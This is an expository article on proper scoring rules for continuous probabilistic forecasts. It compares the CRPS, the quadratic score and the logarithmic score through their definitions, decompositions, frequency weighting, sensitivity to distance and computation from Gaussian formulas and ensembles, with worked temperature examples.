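# Comparing continuous forecasts with distribution-based and density-based scoring rules: the CRPS and the quadratic score

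## What a scoring rule for a whole distribution is

A scoring rule is a function that grades a probabilistic forecast with a single number after the outcome occurs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to meteorology, where forecasters wanted to summarise how well their probability statements performed. Economists also use scoring rules to encourage people to report their beliefs honestly, and statisticians fit models by minimising them.

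When a forecast concerns a quantity such as a temperature or an inflation rate, a scoring rule grades a whole probability distribution. A distribution-based score uses the forecast's cumulative distribution function, and the main example is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. A density-based score uses the forecast's probability density, and the main examples are the quadratic score and the logarithmic score. Under all three, the true distribution gets the best expected score. They can still rank two flawed forecasts differently, so anyone comparing forecasts has to know what each score measures.

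### A forecast as a distribution

A forecast of "15 °C" for tomorrow's noon temperature at an airport leaves out how far the temperature might stray from 15. A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to every range of temperatures, and the forecaster can write it down in two ways.

The density, $p(x)$, is a curve that is never negative and has a total area of 1 under it. The area under it between two temperatures is the probability that the outcome lands between them. The height of the curve is a probability per degree, so it can exceed 1 for a very concentrated forecast. The cumulative distribution function, $F(x)$, is the probability that the temperature is $x$ or lower. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases, and its slope at any point is the density there.

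The standard example is the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, whose density is the bell curve

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The mean $\mu$ sets the centre of the bell and the standard deviation $\sigma$ sets its width. The distribution is written $N(\mu, \sigma^2)$. A forecast of $N(15, 2^2)$ for the airport puts 68 percent of its probability between 13 and 17 °C and 93 percent at or below 18 °C. Its density is about 0.20 per degree at 15 °C and 0.065 per degree at 18 °C. A forecast's spread is its standard deviation, and its bias is the distance between its mean and the true mean.

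Calibration is agreement, over many days, between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, events given a probability of 30 percent should happen about 30 percent of the time. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call calibration a joint property of the forecasts and the observations, since nobody can judge it from the forecasts alone.

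Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster who issues the historical distribution of July temperatures every day in July will usually be well calibrated but not sharp. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

### Proper and strictly proper

Write $S(P, y)$ for the score that a forecast $P$ receives when the outcome is $y$, with lower scores better. One outcome is a poor guide to quality, because a bad forecast can get lucky. The theory therefore works with the expected score, the average over outcomes drawn from some distribution $Q$ with density $q$:

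$$S(P, Q) = \int S(P, y)\, q(y)\, dy.$$

A scoring rule is proper if $S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$. This means that when outcomes come from $Q$, no forecast has a lower expected score than $Q$. The rule is strictly proper if $Q$ is the only forecast that reaches the minimum.

The squared error of the forecast mean is proper but not strictly proper. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, point out that every forecast with the right mean gets the same expected squared error, however distorted the rest of it is. If the true temperature distribution in °C is $N(15, 2^2)$, a forecast of either 0 °C or 30 °C, with equal chances, has the same expected squared error as a forecast of the true distribution.

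The definition of propriety doesn't require tomorrow's temperature to have a true distribution, though it is natural to read $Q$ as one. Bröcker and Smith read the definition as a consistency requirement. A forecaster who believes $Q$ can use it to calculate the expected score of any rival forecast. Under an improper score, the forecaster would sometimes expect a rival to score better than $Q$, even if the outcome really were drawn from $Q$. Propriety depends only on the formula, so one can check it before collecting any data.

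### The three scores

The continuous ranked probability score of a forecast with cumulative function $F$ is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\, dx.$$

The step function $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 0 for thresholds $x$ below the outcome $y$ and 1 from $y$ upwards. It is the cumulative distribution function of a forecast that puts all its probability on $y$. The CRPS squares the difference between the actual forecast's cumulative distribution function and this step function, then integrates over all thresholds $x$.

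At each threshold, the CRPS takes the forecast probability that the temperature is at or below that threshold, compares it with 1 if this happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the gap. Suppose the forecast is $N(15, 2^2)$ and the temperature turns out to be 18 °C. The forecast gave a probability of 0.69 to "16 or lower", which did not happen, so the squared gap at 16 °C is 0.48. It gave 0.99 to "20 or lower", which did happen, so the squared gap at 20 °C is almost zero. Integrating the squared gap over all thresholds gives a CRPS of 1.99 °C. The CRPS is in degrees, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one value it equals the absolute error.

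The quadratic score uses the density:

$$\mathrm{QS}(p, y) = \int p(x)^2\, dx - 2\,p(y).$$

The second term lowers the score by twice the forecast density at the outcome. The first term does not depend on the outcome and is larger for a concentrated forecast than for a diffuse one. Bröcker and Smith call this rule the "proper linear score".

The logarithmic score is

$$\mathrm{LogS}(p, y) = -\ln p(y),$$

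minus the natural logarithm of the density at the outcome. It is a local score, meaning one that depends only on the density the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The quadratic score is not local, because its integral runs over the whole density. Meteorologists often call the logarithmic score "ignorance".

For the same forecast and the same 18 °C outcome, the quadratic score is 0.012 and the logarithmic score is 2.74 (all three values are calculated from the closed formulas for Gaussian forecasts). The scores are on different scales, so it means nothing that 2.74 is larger than the CRPS of 1.99. A negative score does not indicate a problem either. Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change how forecasts compare.

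The CRPS is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean, and the quadratic score is strictly proper among densities whose square has a finite integral. The logarithmic score is strictly proper among distributions that have a density. Some papers use the opposite sign, where higher is better, so it is worth checking the sign convention before copying a formula.

### Why propriety needs care

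Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster often finds it easier to analyse how different forecasts would affect the verification score than to analyse the weather. The forecaster may then resort to "hedging" or "playing the system" by announcing something other than what he expects.

Even a score that looks sensible can give a forecaster a better expected score for reporting a distribution they don't believe. One example is minus the density at the outcome, $-p(y)$, which favors forecasts that put a lot of density where the temperature lands. Bröcker and Smith call this the naive linear score, and it is improper.

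Suppose the truth is $N(0, 1)$ and the forecast is $N(0, s^2)$, with the right mean and a spread of $s$. The expected naive score is minus the integral of the product of the two densities. That integral equals the density at zero of the difference between two independent draws, one from each distribution. The difference is Gaussian with variance $1 + s^2$, so the expected score is

$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(1+s^2)}}.$$

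This expression keeps falling as $s$ shrinks, so the forecaster scores best by announcing a spread as close to zero as possible, whatever the real uncertainty.

The quadratic score doubles the naive score and adds $\int p^2$, which for this forecast is $1/(2s\sqrt{\pi})$. The worked values below show the effect.

| Forecast spread $s$ | Expected naive score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
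| 0.1 | −0.397 | 2.027 |
| 0.5 | −0.357 | −0.149 |
| 1 (the truth) | −0.282 | −0.282 |
| 2 | −0.178 | −0.216 |

As the spread goes to zero, the $-2p(y)$ term lowers the score by at most about 0.80 on average, while the integral term grows without limit. The minimum moves to $s = 1$, the correct spread.

The naive score can also favor a forecast that is plainly wrong. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, compare the true $N(0,1)$ with a flat forecast that spreads all its probability evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The flat forecast gets the better expected score whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, about 0.83. Near that limit, it gives zero probability to outcomes that occur roughly 40 percent of the time.

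Gneiting and Raftery note that a published variant, which adds up the forecast density over a neighbourhood of the outcome, is also improper. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under mild smoothness conditions, the only proper local scores for a continuous quantity are the logarithmic score and rescaled or shifted versions of it. Any other proper score therefore has to use more of the forecast than its density at the outcome.

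### Where the scores came from

Brier's 1950 paper proposed the squared-error score for probabilities of events such as rain. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score in a 1952 paper, reprinted as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. According to Bröcker and Smith, he even suggested that the Met Office's funding should vary with it. Edward Epstein introduced the ranked probability score, for ordered categories, in 1969, as the conference abstract *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014) recounts. James Matheson and Robert Winkler extended the idea to continuous quantities in a research report, Matheson and Winkler (1973), *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, and a journal article, Matheson and Winkler (1976), *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 journal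 article, which began as a 2005 report, characterised proper scoring rules on general outcome spaces and remains a standard reference.

### Score entropy and divergence

The expected score of any forecast splits into two parts:

$$S(P, Q) = \underbrace{S(Q, Q)}_{\text{score entropy}} + \underbrace{S(P, Q) - S(Q, Q)}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The score entropy is the expected score of a forecast that equals the true distribution. It reflects how unpredictable the quantity is, and no forecast can have a lower expected score. The divergence is the amount by which a forecast's expected score exceeds the entropy. It is never negative for a proper score, and for a strictly proper score it is zero only when $P = Q$.

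For the quadratic score the split takes one line of algebra. Expanding the squared difference between the two densities gives

$$\int (p - q)^2\,dx = \int p^2\,dx - 2\int p\,q\,dx + \int q^2\,dx.$$

The first two terms on the right are the expected quadratic score of $p$, so this score equals the squared distance between the densities minus $\int q^2$. The term $\int q^2$ does not depend on the forecast, and the squared distance is zero only if the forecast is right. This is the general reason the integral term removes the incentive to announce too small a spread.

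The CRPS splits threshold by threshold. Let $G$ be the true cumulative function. At a threshold $x$ the outcome falls at or below $x$ with probability $G(x)$, and the expected squared gap is

$$G(1-F)^2 + (1-G)F^2 = (F-G)^2 + G(1-G).$$

Integrating the first term over $x$ gives the divergence, and integrating the second gives the score entropy. Matheson and Winkler gave this split in their 1973 report, describing one term as rewarding honesty and the other as rewarding expertise or sharpness.

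| Score | Score entropy | Divergence | Name of the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | $\int G(1-G)\,dx$ | $\int (F-G)^2\,dx$ | squared distance between cumulative functions |
| Quadratic | $-\int q^2\,dx$ | $\int (p-q)^2\,dx$ | squared distance between densities |
| Logarithmic | $-\int q \ln q\,dx$ | $\int q \ln (q/p)\,dx$ | Kullback-Leibler divergence |

The first two divergences are symmetric, so swapping the forecast and the truth does not change them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric, because it averages over the true distribution. If the truth is $N(0, 1)$ and the forecast is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the divergence is 0.81. Swapping them gives 0.32 (worked calculations).

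When two forecasters predict the same outcomes, they share the same score entropy, so it cancels when their scores are compared. Over a long enough record, the difference between their average scores approaches the difference between their average divergences. A forecaster who always issues the true distribution has zero divergence under every strictly proper score, including these three, and therefore beats any competitor who doesn't.

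Strict propriety guarantees nothing more. If both forecasts are wrong, the definition does not determine which has the smaller divergence, and the three formulas in the table measure distance from the truth in different ways. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable. In practice nearly every forecast is imperfect, so the order usually depends on which kinds of error each score penalises most.

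## How the two kinds of score are built and which errors each one sees

The quadratic score and the CRPS are both limits of the Brier score, the squared-error rule for probability forecasts of events such as rain. The only difference in their construction is that the quadratic score applies this rule to whether the outcome lands in a given narrow interval, while the CRPS applies it to whether the outcome exceeds a given value. Most disagreements between the two scores follow from this difference.

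### From bins to the quadratic score

Cut the temperature axis into bins of width $h$ and let $p_i$ be the forecast probability of bin $i$. If the outcome lands in bin $j$, the Brier score compares $p_j$ with 1 and every other $p_i$ with 0, then adds up the squared gaps:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = (p_j - 1)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} p_i^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 - 2p_j + 1.$$

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) gives the same expansion divided by the number of bins. The limit is easier to follow without that division.

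When the bins are narrow, the probability of a bin is roughly its width times the density there, so $p_j \approx h\,p(y)$. The sum of squares is about $\sum_i h^2 p(x_i)^2$, which is $h$ times an ordinary approximation to $\int p^2\,dx$. Both terms therefore shrink in proportion to $h$, and

$$\frac{\mathrm{Brier} - 1}{h} \;\longrightarrow\; \int p(x)^2\,dx - 2\,p(y),$$

which is the quadratic score. The subtraction and the division are necessary because the raw Brier score tends to 1 for every forecast that has a density. No such forecast gives much probability to a very narrow bin, so they all look almost equally bad.

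For the airport forecast of $N(15, 2^2)$ and an outcome of 18 °C, the rescaled Brier score quickly approaches the quadratic score as the bins narrow (worked calculation). One-degree bins centred on whole degrees give a Brier score of 1.0084, which rescales to 0.0084. Bins a tenth of a degree wide give a rescaled score of 0.0115, which matches the quadratic score to four decimal places.

### From cumulative bins to the CRPS

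The ranked probability score uses the same bins but adds up their probabilities first. Let $F_k = p_1 + \dots + p_k$ be the forecast probability that the outcome lands in bin $k$ or lower, and let $o_k$ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The score is $\sum_k (F_k - o_k)^2$.

Cumulative probabilities do not shrink when the bins get narrower. Halving $h$ leaves each term about the same size and doubles the number of terms, so the ranked probability score grows like $1/h$. Multiplying by $h$ turns the sum into an approximation to an integral:

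$$h \sum_k (F_k - o_k)^2 \;\longrightarrow\; \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx = \mathrm{CRPS}(F, y).$$

For the airport forecast, one-degree bins already give a score of 1.98 °C, close to the limit of 1.99 °C. The CRPS is in degrees because its rescaling multiplies by the bin width, and the quadratic score is in units of one over degrees because its rescaling divides by that width.

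Each term in the cumulative sum is itself a Brier score for a yes-or-no question. The forecast probability that the outcome exceeds $x$ is $1 - F(x)$, and

$$\big((1 - F(x)) - \mathbf{1}\{y > x\}\big)^2 = \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2,$$

so the CRPS is the Brier score for "will the outcome exceed $x$?", integrated over every $x$. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, point out that the Brier score at a single threshold is proper but not strictly proper, since it checks the cumulative function at one point only. Integrating over all thresholds checks the whole curve.

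The quadratic score can also be read as a sum of Brier scores over separate bins, with one question per bin, such as "will the temperature fall between 20.0 and 20.1 °C?". To answer an exceedance question, a forecaster adds up all the density above the threshold, so errors that cancel within that range don't affect the answer. Errors can't cancel this way in an interval question, but its answer is the same whether the missing probability went one degree away or fifty.

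### Density or cumulative function, squared or logarithmic penalty

The CRPS and the logarithmic score differ in both the part of the forecast they use and the penalty they apply to a wrong probability. These two choices are independent, so there are four combinations, although people often treat these two scores as the natural options.

| | Density (interval questions) | Cumulative function (exceedance questions) |
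|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty | quadratic score: $\int p^2\,dx - 2p(y)$ | CRPS: $\int_{-\infty}^{y} F^2\,dx + \int_{y}^{\infty} (1-F)^2\,dx$ |
| Logarithmic penalty | logarithmic score: $-\ln p(y)$ | continuous ranked logarithmic score: $-\int_{-\infty}^{y} \ln(1-F)\,dx - \int_{y}^{\infty} \ln F\,dx$ |

The logarithmic score can be built from the bins in the same way as the quadratic score, by replacing each squared gap with minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Bin $j$ contributes $-\ln p_j$, which is about $-\ln p(y) - \ln h$. Every other bin contributes $-\ln(1 - p_i)$, which is about $p_i$, and those add up to nearly 1. The total is therefore about the logarithmic score plus a constant that is the same for all forecasts.

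The continuous ranked logarithmic score is the least familiar of the four. Juutilainen, Tamminen and Röning published it in 2012 as the "exceedance probability score". That year, Tödter and Ahrens also introduced a continuous ranked version of the ignorance score, by analogy with the CRPS, in *Generalization of information-based concepts in forecast verification*. At each threshold, the score takes the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the side where the outcome fell. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, describe it as combining the CRPS's sensitivity to distance with a logarithmic penalty, which gives more weight to events that had a very low forecast probability. For the airport forecast and an outcome of 18 °C, the score is about 5.7 °C.

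Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7, and two forecasters announce 0.9 and 0.5. The squared penalty gives both a divergence of 0.04, because both are off by 0.2. The logarithmic penalty gives 0.154 for the forecast of 0.9 and 0.082 for the forecast of 0.5. Machete proves that, in general, when two forecasts have errors that differ only in sign, the logarithmic score favors the more uncertain one, while the Brier score rates them equally. For densities, he shows that the quadratic score and the CRPS also rate errors of opposite sign equally.

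The two penalties are close relatives when the forecast is nearly right, and Tödter and Ahrens describe the Brier score as a second-order approximation of the ignorance score. For densities, expanding the Kullback-Leibler divergence around the truth gives

$$\int q \ln\frac{q}{p}\,dx \approx \frac{1}{2}\int \frac{(p-q)^2}{q}\,dx.$$

For small errors, the logarithmic score's divergence is approximately proportional to the quadratic divergence with each squared gap divided by the true density. An error of a given size in the density is therefore penalized a hundred times more where the true density is a hundred times lower. For this reason alone, a forecast that slightly misstates the tails can do well on the quadratic score and badly on the logarithmic score.

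There are also scores between the two penalties. The density power divergence scores take the form

$$\int p(x)^{1+\alpha}\,dx - \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)\,p(y)^{\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the quadratic score, and letting $\alpha$ shrink towards 0 gives the logarithmic score up to a constant. Changing $\alpha$ changes the penalty, but every score in this family depends on the density. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a benchmark for models that predict distributions from tabular data, reports the quadratic and logarithmic scores alongside the CRPS and its logarithmic counterpart.

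### The two divergences by frequency

The other choice, between the density and the cumulative function, is easiest to compare by splitting forecast errors into waves. The characteristic function of a distribution,

$$\varphi_p(u) = \int e^{iux}\,p(x)\,dx,$$

measures how much of the density's shape lies at each frequency $u$. Low frequencies describe broad features such as where the distribution sits. High frequencies describe fine features such as narrow peaks, and a frequency of $u$ corresponds to a wavelength of $2\pi/u$.

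Plancherel's theorem says that the integral of a squared function equals the integral of its squared transform, divided by $2\pi$. Applied to the gap between the forecast density $p$ and the true density $q$, it gives

$$\int (p-q)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int |\varphi_p(u) - \varphi_q(u)|^2\,du.$$

The gap between the cumulative functions is the running integral of the gap between the densities. Integrating a wave of frequency $u$ divides its height by $u$, since the ups and downs of a fast wave cancel almost at once. Squaring turns this into a division by $u^2$:

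$$\int (F-G)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int \frac{|\varphi_p(u) - \varphi_q(u)|^2}{u^2}\,du.$$

The quadratic score thus weights all frequencies equally, while the CRPS gives a feature a quarter of the weight when its wavelength halves. Only these relative weights are meaningful, because the frequency where the two formulas agree, $u = 1$, depends on the unit of measurement.

The difference is largest near frequency zero. For small $u$, the gap between the characteristic functions is approximately $u$ times the bias, so the quadratic integrand vanishes at zero frequency, while the CRPS integrand tends to the square of the bias. At low frequencies, a biased forecast therefore adds to the CRPS divergence but adds almost nothing to the quadratic divergence.

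Waghmare and Ziegel place the CRPS in the wider family of energy scores, which weight frequencies by $1/|u|^{1+\beta}$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 2. The CRPS has $\beta = 1$. The quadratic score weights all frequencies equally, which would require $\beta = -1$, outside the allowed range. With equal weights, the integral is infinite for a forecast that puts all its probability on single points, because such a forecast has features at every frequency. This is why the quadratic score, unlike the CRPS, needs a density.

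A score with a Gaussian kernel gives nearly equal weight to low frequencies and rapidly decreasing weight to higher ones, so it amounts to the quadratic score after smoothing both densities. Like the CRPS, it is insensitive to fine detail, but like the quadratic score, it stops increasing with the distance between two forecasts once they are far apart.

### A displaced forecast and a rippled one

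Let the truth be $N(0,1)$. Suppose first that the forecasts have the correct spread of 1 and the wrong mean, with a bias of $b$. The quadratic divergence then has the closed form $(1 - e^{-b^2/4})/\sqrt{\pi}$. The CRPS divergence is

$$b\,\big(2\Phi(b/\sqrt{2}) - 1\big) - \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\big(1 - e^{-b^2/4}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative function of $N(0,1)$. The logarithmic divergence is $b^2/2$.

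The second kind of error multiplies the true density by $1 + \cos(20x)$. This forecast has the right mean and overall shape, but its density oscillates between zero and twice the correct height, with a wavelength of 0.31. All the values below are calculated.

| Error in the forecast | Quadratic divergence | CRPS divergence | Logarithmic divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of 1 | 0.125 | 0.271 | 0.5 |
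| Bias of 5 | 0.563 | 3.87 | 12.5 |
| Bias of 50 | 0.564 | 48.9 | 1,250 |
| Ripple, $1+\cos(20x)$ | 0.141 | 0.00035 | 0.69 |

Under the quadratic score, cutting a forecast's bias from 50 standard deviations to 5 gains about 0.001. In the squared distance between two densities, only the overlap term $-2\int pq$ depends on their locations. At a bias of 5 the two bell curves barely overlap, so that term is already close to zero and moving the forecast further away changes almost nothing. The CRPS divergence, by contrast, keeps rising by nearly one unit for each extra unit of bias.

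The ranking of errors reverses for the ripple. Under the quadratic score, the ripple has the same divergence as a bias of 1.07 standard deviations. Under the CRPS, the equivalent bias is only 0.035. The forecast cumulative distribution function is never off by more than about 0.02, so the forecast probability of exceeding any threshold is nearly right, but the probability of falling in an interval can be very wrong. For example, the ripple's first trough to the right of zero is at 0.157. An interval of width 0.1 centred there has a true probability of 3.9 percent, but the rippled forecast gives it 0.6 percent.

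The frequency weights explain the last row. The ripple has frequency 20, so the CRPS divides 0.141 by 400, which gives 0.00035. A ripple four times slower, $1 + \cos(5x)$, leaves the quadratic divergence at 0.14 but raises the CRPS divergence to about 0.006.

Neither result is an error in the score, since strict propriety does not determine how wrong forecasts rank against each other. But the quadratic score gives almost no information about which of two badly placed forecasts is closer, and the CRPS gives little information about whether a model has found the right narrow peaks unless the record is very long.

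### What "sensitive to distance" means

The statistician Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein precisely defined sensitivity to distance in 1970 for ordered categories, and the definition carries over to continuous quantities. Forecast B is more distant from the outcome $y$ than forecast A if B's cumulative function is at least as high as A's at every threshold below $y$, no higher at every threshold from $y$ upwards, and different somewhere. In other words, one can turn A into B by moving probability away from the outcome without carrying any across it. A score is sensitive to distance if A always scores better than B in such cases.

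The CRPS meets this definition. Its integrand is $F^2$ at thresholds below the outcome, where it increases with $F$, and $(1-F)^2$ at thresholds above the outcome, where it decreases with $F$. A more distant forecast is therefore at least as bad at every threshold and worse at some.

The quadratic score fails it, as three forecasts for an outcome of 18 °C show. Each spreads half of its probability evenly between 17.5 and 18.5 °C, but they differ in where they put the other half (worked calculations).

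| Where the other half goes | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 18.5 to 19.5 °C | −0.50 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Evenly over 27.5 to 28.5 °C | −0.50 | 0.69 | 2.54 |
| Evenly over 25 to 35 °C | −0.725 | 0.69 | 2.67 |

The first two forecasts tie on the quadratic score, though one puts its remaining probability next to the outcome and the other ten degrees away. The third forecast is more distant than the first by Staël von Holstein's definition, yet it gets a better quadratic score. Spreading its distant half thinly lowers $\int p^2$, and the formula has no penalty for distance from the outcome.

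Both density-based scores share this property, because the outcome enters their formulas only through $p(y)$ and everything else depends on the forecast alone. Rearranging the remaining density without changing its heights therefore leaves the score unchanged. *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* criticizes commonly used scoring rules in its abstract for ignoring any ordering of events, and it constructs strictly proper families that account for ordering. Pic and colleagues report the criticism that density-based scores do not encourage high probability near the outcome. Forecasters disagree about whether a good score should reward near misses.

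The word "distance" has another meaning in this literature. *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* calls a score effective if a forecaster's expected score always gets worse as the forecast moves further from the truth, as measured by some chosen distance between distributions. The quadratic score is effective with respect to the distance between densities. That distance ignores how far apart the two densities are on the temperature axis, so a score can be effective and still be insensitive to distance in Staël von Holstein's sense.

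### How each score grows with a miss

The effect of a single surprising outcome is easier to see in individual scores than in expected scores. The table gives the scores of an $N(0,1)$ forecast as the outcome moves away from the forecast mean (worked calculations).

| Outcome | CRPS | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | −0.516 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.202 | 1.42 |
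| 2 | 1.45 | 0.174 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 0.273 | 5.42 |
| 5 | 4.44 | 0.282 | 13.42 |
| 10 | 9.44 | 0.282 | 50.92 |

The CRPS grows slowly while the outcome is near the centre of the forecast, and then by almost exactly one unit for each extra unit of miss. Far from the forecast it equals the distance from the mean minus a constant, which is 0.56 here. This holds for any forecast with a finite mean. If the outcome has a bounded range, so does the CRPS. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) uses this property in a wagering mechanism. It scales renewable energy production to lie between 0 and 1, so one minus the CRPS also lies between 0 and 1 and can be used directly in a payoff.

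The quadratic score cannot exceed $\int p^2$, because $p(y)$ cannot be negative. For a Gaussian forecast of spread $\sigma$, this ceiling is $1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$. The score of the $N(0,1)$ forecast is within 0.01 of its ceiling at an outcome of 3. The penalty for a complete miss therefore depends on how concentrated the forecast was, not on how far it was from the outcome. The ceiling is 2.82 for a forecast with a spread of 0.1 and 0.14 for one with a spread of 2.

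The logarithmic score of a Gaussian forecast grows with the square of the miss. Under a standard Gaussian, one outcome at 10 adds as much to the total score as about 36 outcomes at 1. The square comes from the Gaussian shape, and a forecast with exponential tails gives linear growth instead. The continuous ranked logarithmic score of a Gaussian forecast eventually grows with the cube of the miss, because it adds up a penalty at every threshold between the forecast and the outcome, and that penalty grows with the square of the threshold's distance from the forecast.

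The logarithmic score can also jump to infinity where the other two change much less. For a forecast spread evenly over 17.5 to 19.5 °C, moving the outcome from 19.4 to 19.6 °C raises the CRPS from 0.57 to 0.77 °C and the quadratic score from −0.5 to 0.5. The logarithmic score rises from 0.69 to infinity because the forecast density at 19.6 °C is zero. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this as a harsh penalty that applies however close the forecast was overall.

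How fast a penalty grows with the size of the error determines whether one large miss outweighs many small ones. Landsgesell and colleagues illustrate this with point forecasts of a sine curve between −3 and 3. One forecast is off by 0.1 everywhere. Another is exact except between −0.2 and 0.2, where it is off by 2. For point forecasts, an energy score is the absolute error raised to the power $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.2$, the forecast with the isolated large error ranks first of the five they compare. At $\beta = 2$, it ranks fourth and the forecast with the constant error ranks first. At $\beta = 1$, where the energy score is the CRPS, the average errors work out to 0.10 for the constant error and 0.13 for the isolated one, so the forecast with the constant error scores slightly better.

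## Computing the scores from formulas, quantiles or samples

The CRPS and the quadratic score both contain an integral, and how to evaluate it depends on the form of the forecast. For a named distribution such as a Gaussian, the integral usually has an exact formula. Weather centres issue ensembles, which are sets of simulated outcomes, and epidemic forecasters often report a list of quantiles. The CRPS is easy to compute in all these cases. The quadratic score needs a density, so anyone scoring a set of samples must first estimate one, and the choice of method can change the score a lot.

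### A Gaussian forecast

Let the forecast be $N(m, s^2)$ and let $z = (y-m)/s$ be the number of standard deviations between the outcome and the forecast mean. With $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and cumulative function of $N(0,1)$, the three scores are

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = s\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

$$\mathrm{QS} = \frac{1}{2s\sqrt{\pi}} - \frac{2\varphi(z)}{s}, \qquad \mathrm{LogS} = \ln s + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \frac{z^2}{2}.$$

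*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) gives CRPS formulas for about two dozen families of distributions, including the gamma, the log-normal and mixtures of Gaussians.

For a temperature forecast of $N(20, 2^2)$ and an outcome of 23 °C, $z = (23 - 20)/2 = 1.5$, $\varphi(z) = 0.1295$ and $\Phi(z) = 0.9332$.

- The CRPS is $2 \times [1.5 \times 0.8664 + 0.2590 - 0.5642] = 1.99$ °C.
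- The quadratic score is $0.1410 - 0.1295 = 0.0115$ per °C.
- The logarithmic score is $0.693 + 0.919 + 1.125 = 2.74$.

The formula for the CRPS multiplies by the spread $s$ and the formula for the quadratic score divides by it, so the two scores have different units. In Fahrenheit the same forecast has a CRPS of 3.58, a quadratic score of 0.0064 and a logarithmic score of 3.32. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds $\ln 1.8$ to the logarithmic score of every forecast, so differences in that score between forecasts stay the same.

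### Samples and ensembles

Gneiting and Raftery showed that the CRPS can be written with average distances instead of an integral:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. To check this, count the thresholds between two values. The first average equals the integral of $F$ below the outcome plus the integral of $1-F$ above it. The second term equals the integral of $F(1-F)$ over all thresholds. Subtracting leaves $F^2$ below the outcome and $(1-F)^2$ above it, which is the CRPS.

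For an ensemble $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the averages run over the members:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} |x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|.$$

Suppose five members predict 17, 19, 20, 21 and 24 °C and the outcome is 23 °C. The members miss the outcome by 3.2 °C on average. The absolute differences between members add up to 64 °C over the 25 ordered pairs, so the second term is $64/50 = 1.28$ °C and the CRPS is $3.2 - 1.28 = 1.92$ °C.

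The double sum is slow for large samples, since 20,000 draws make 400 million pairs. Jordan and colleagues use an equivalent formula that needs only a sort. With the draws in increasing order $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(N)}$, it is

$$\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i} (x_{(i)} - y)\left(N\,\mathbf{1}\{y < x_{(i)}\} - i + \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A small ensemble gets a worse CRPS on average than the distribution it was drawn from. The double sum includes each member paired with itself, and those zeros lower the average difference between members, half of which is subtracted in the score. For Gaussian members with spread $s$, the excess averages $s/(N\sqrt{\pi})$. With a spread of 2 °C, that is 0.11 °C for 10 members and 0.02 °C for 50.

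This also rewards overconfidence. If the truth is $N(0,1)$, the expected score is best at a spread of 0.69 for a five-member ensemble, 0.83 for ten members and 0.96 for fifty (worked calculations). The adjusted or "fair" CRPS removes the effect by replacing $2N^2$ with $2N(N-1)$, which lowers the score in the five-member example from 1.92 to 1.60 °C.

The correction assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution. Some post-processing methods for weather ensembles adjust each member using the ensemble mean, which makes the members dependent. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) shows that such a method can lower the adjusted CRPS of an already reliable ensemble by spreading its members too widely. By Roberts's formulas, if the predictable signal is much larger than the noise, minimising the adjusted score multiplies a five-member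 ensemble's deviations from its mean by 1.58, while minimising the ordinary score leaves them unchanged (worked calculation).

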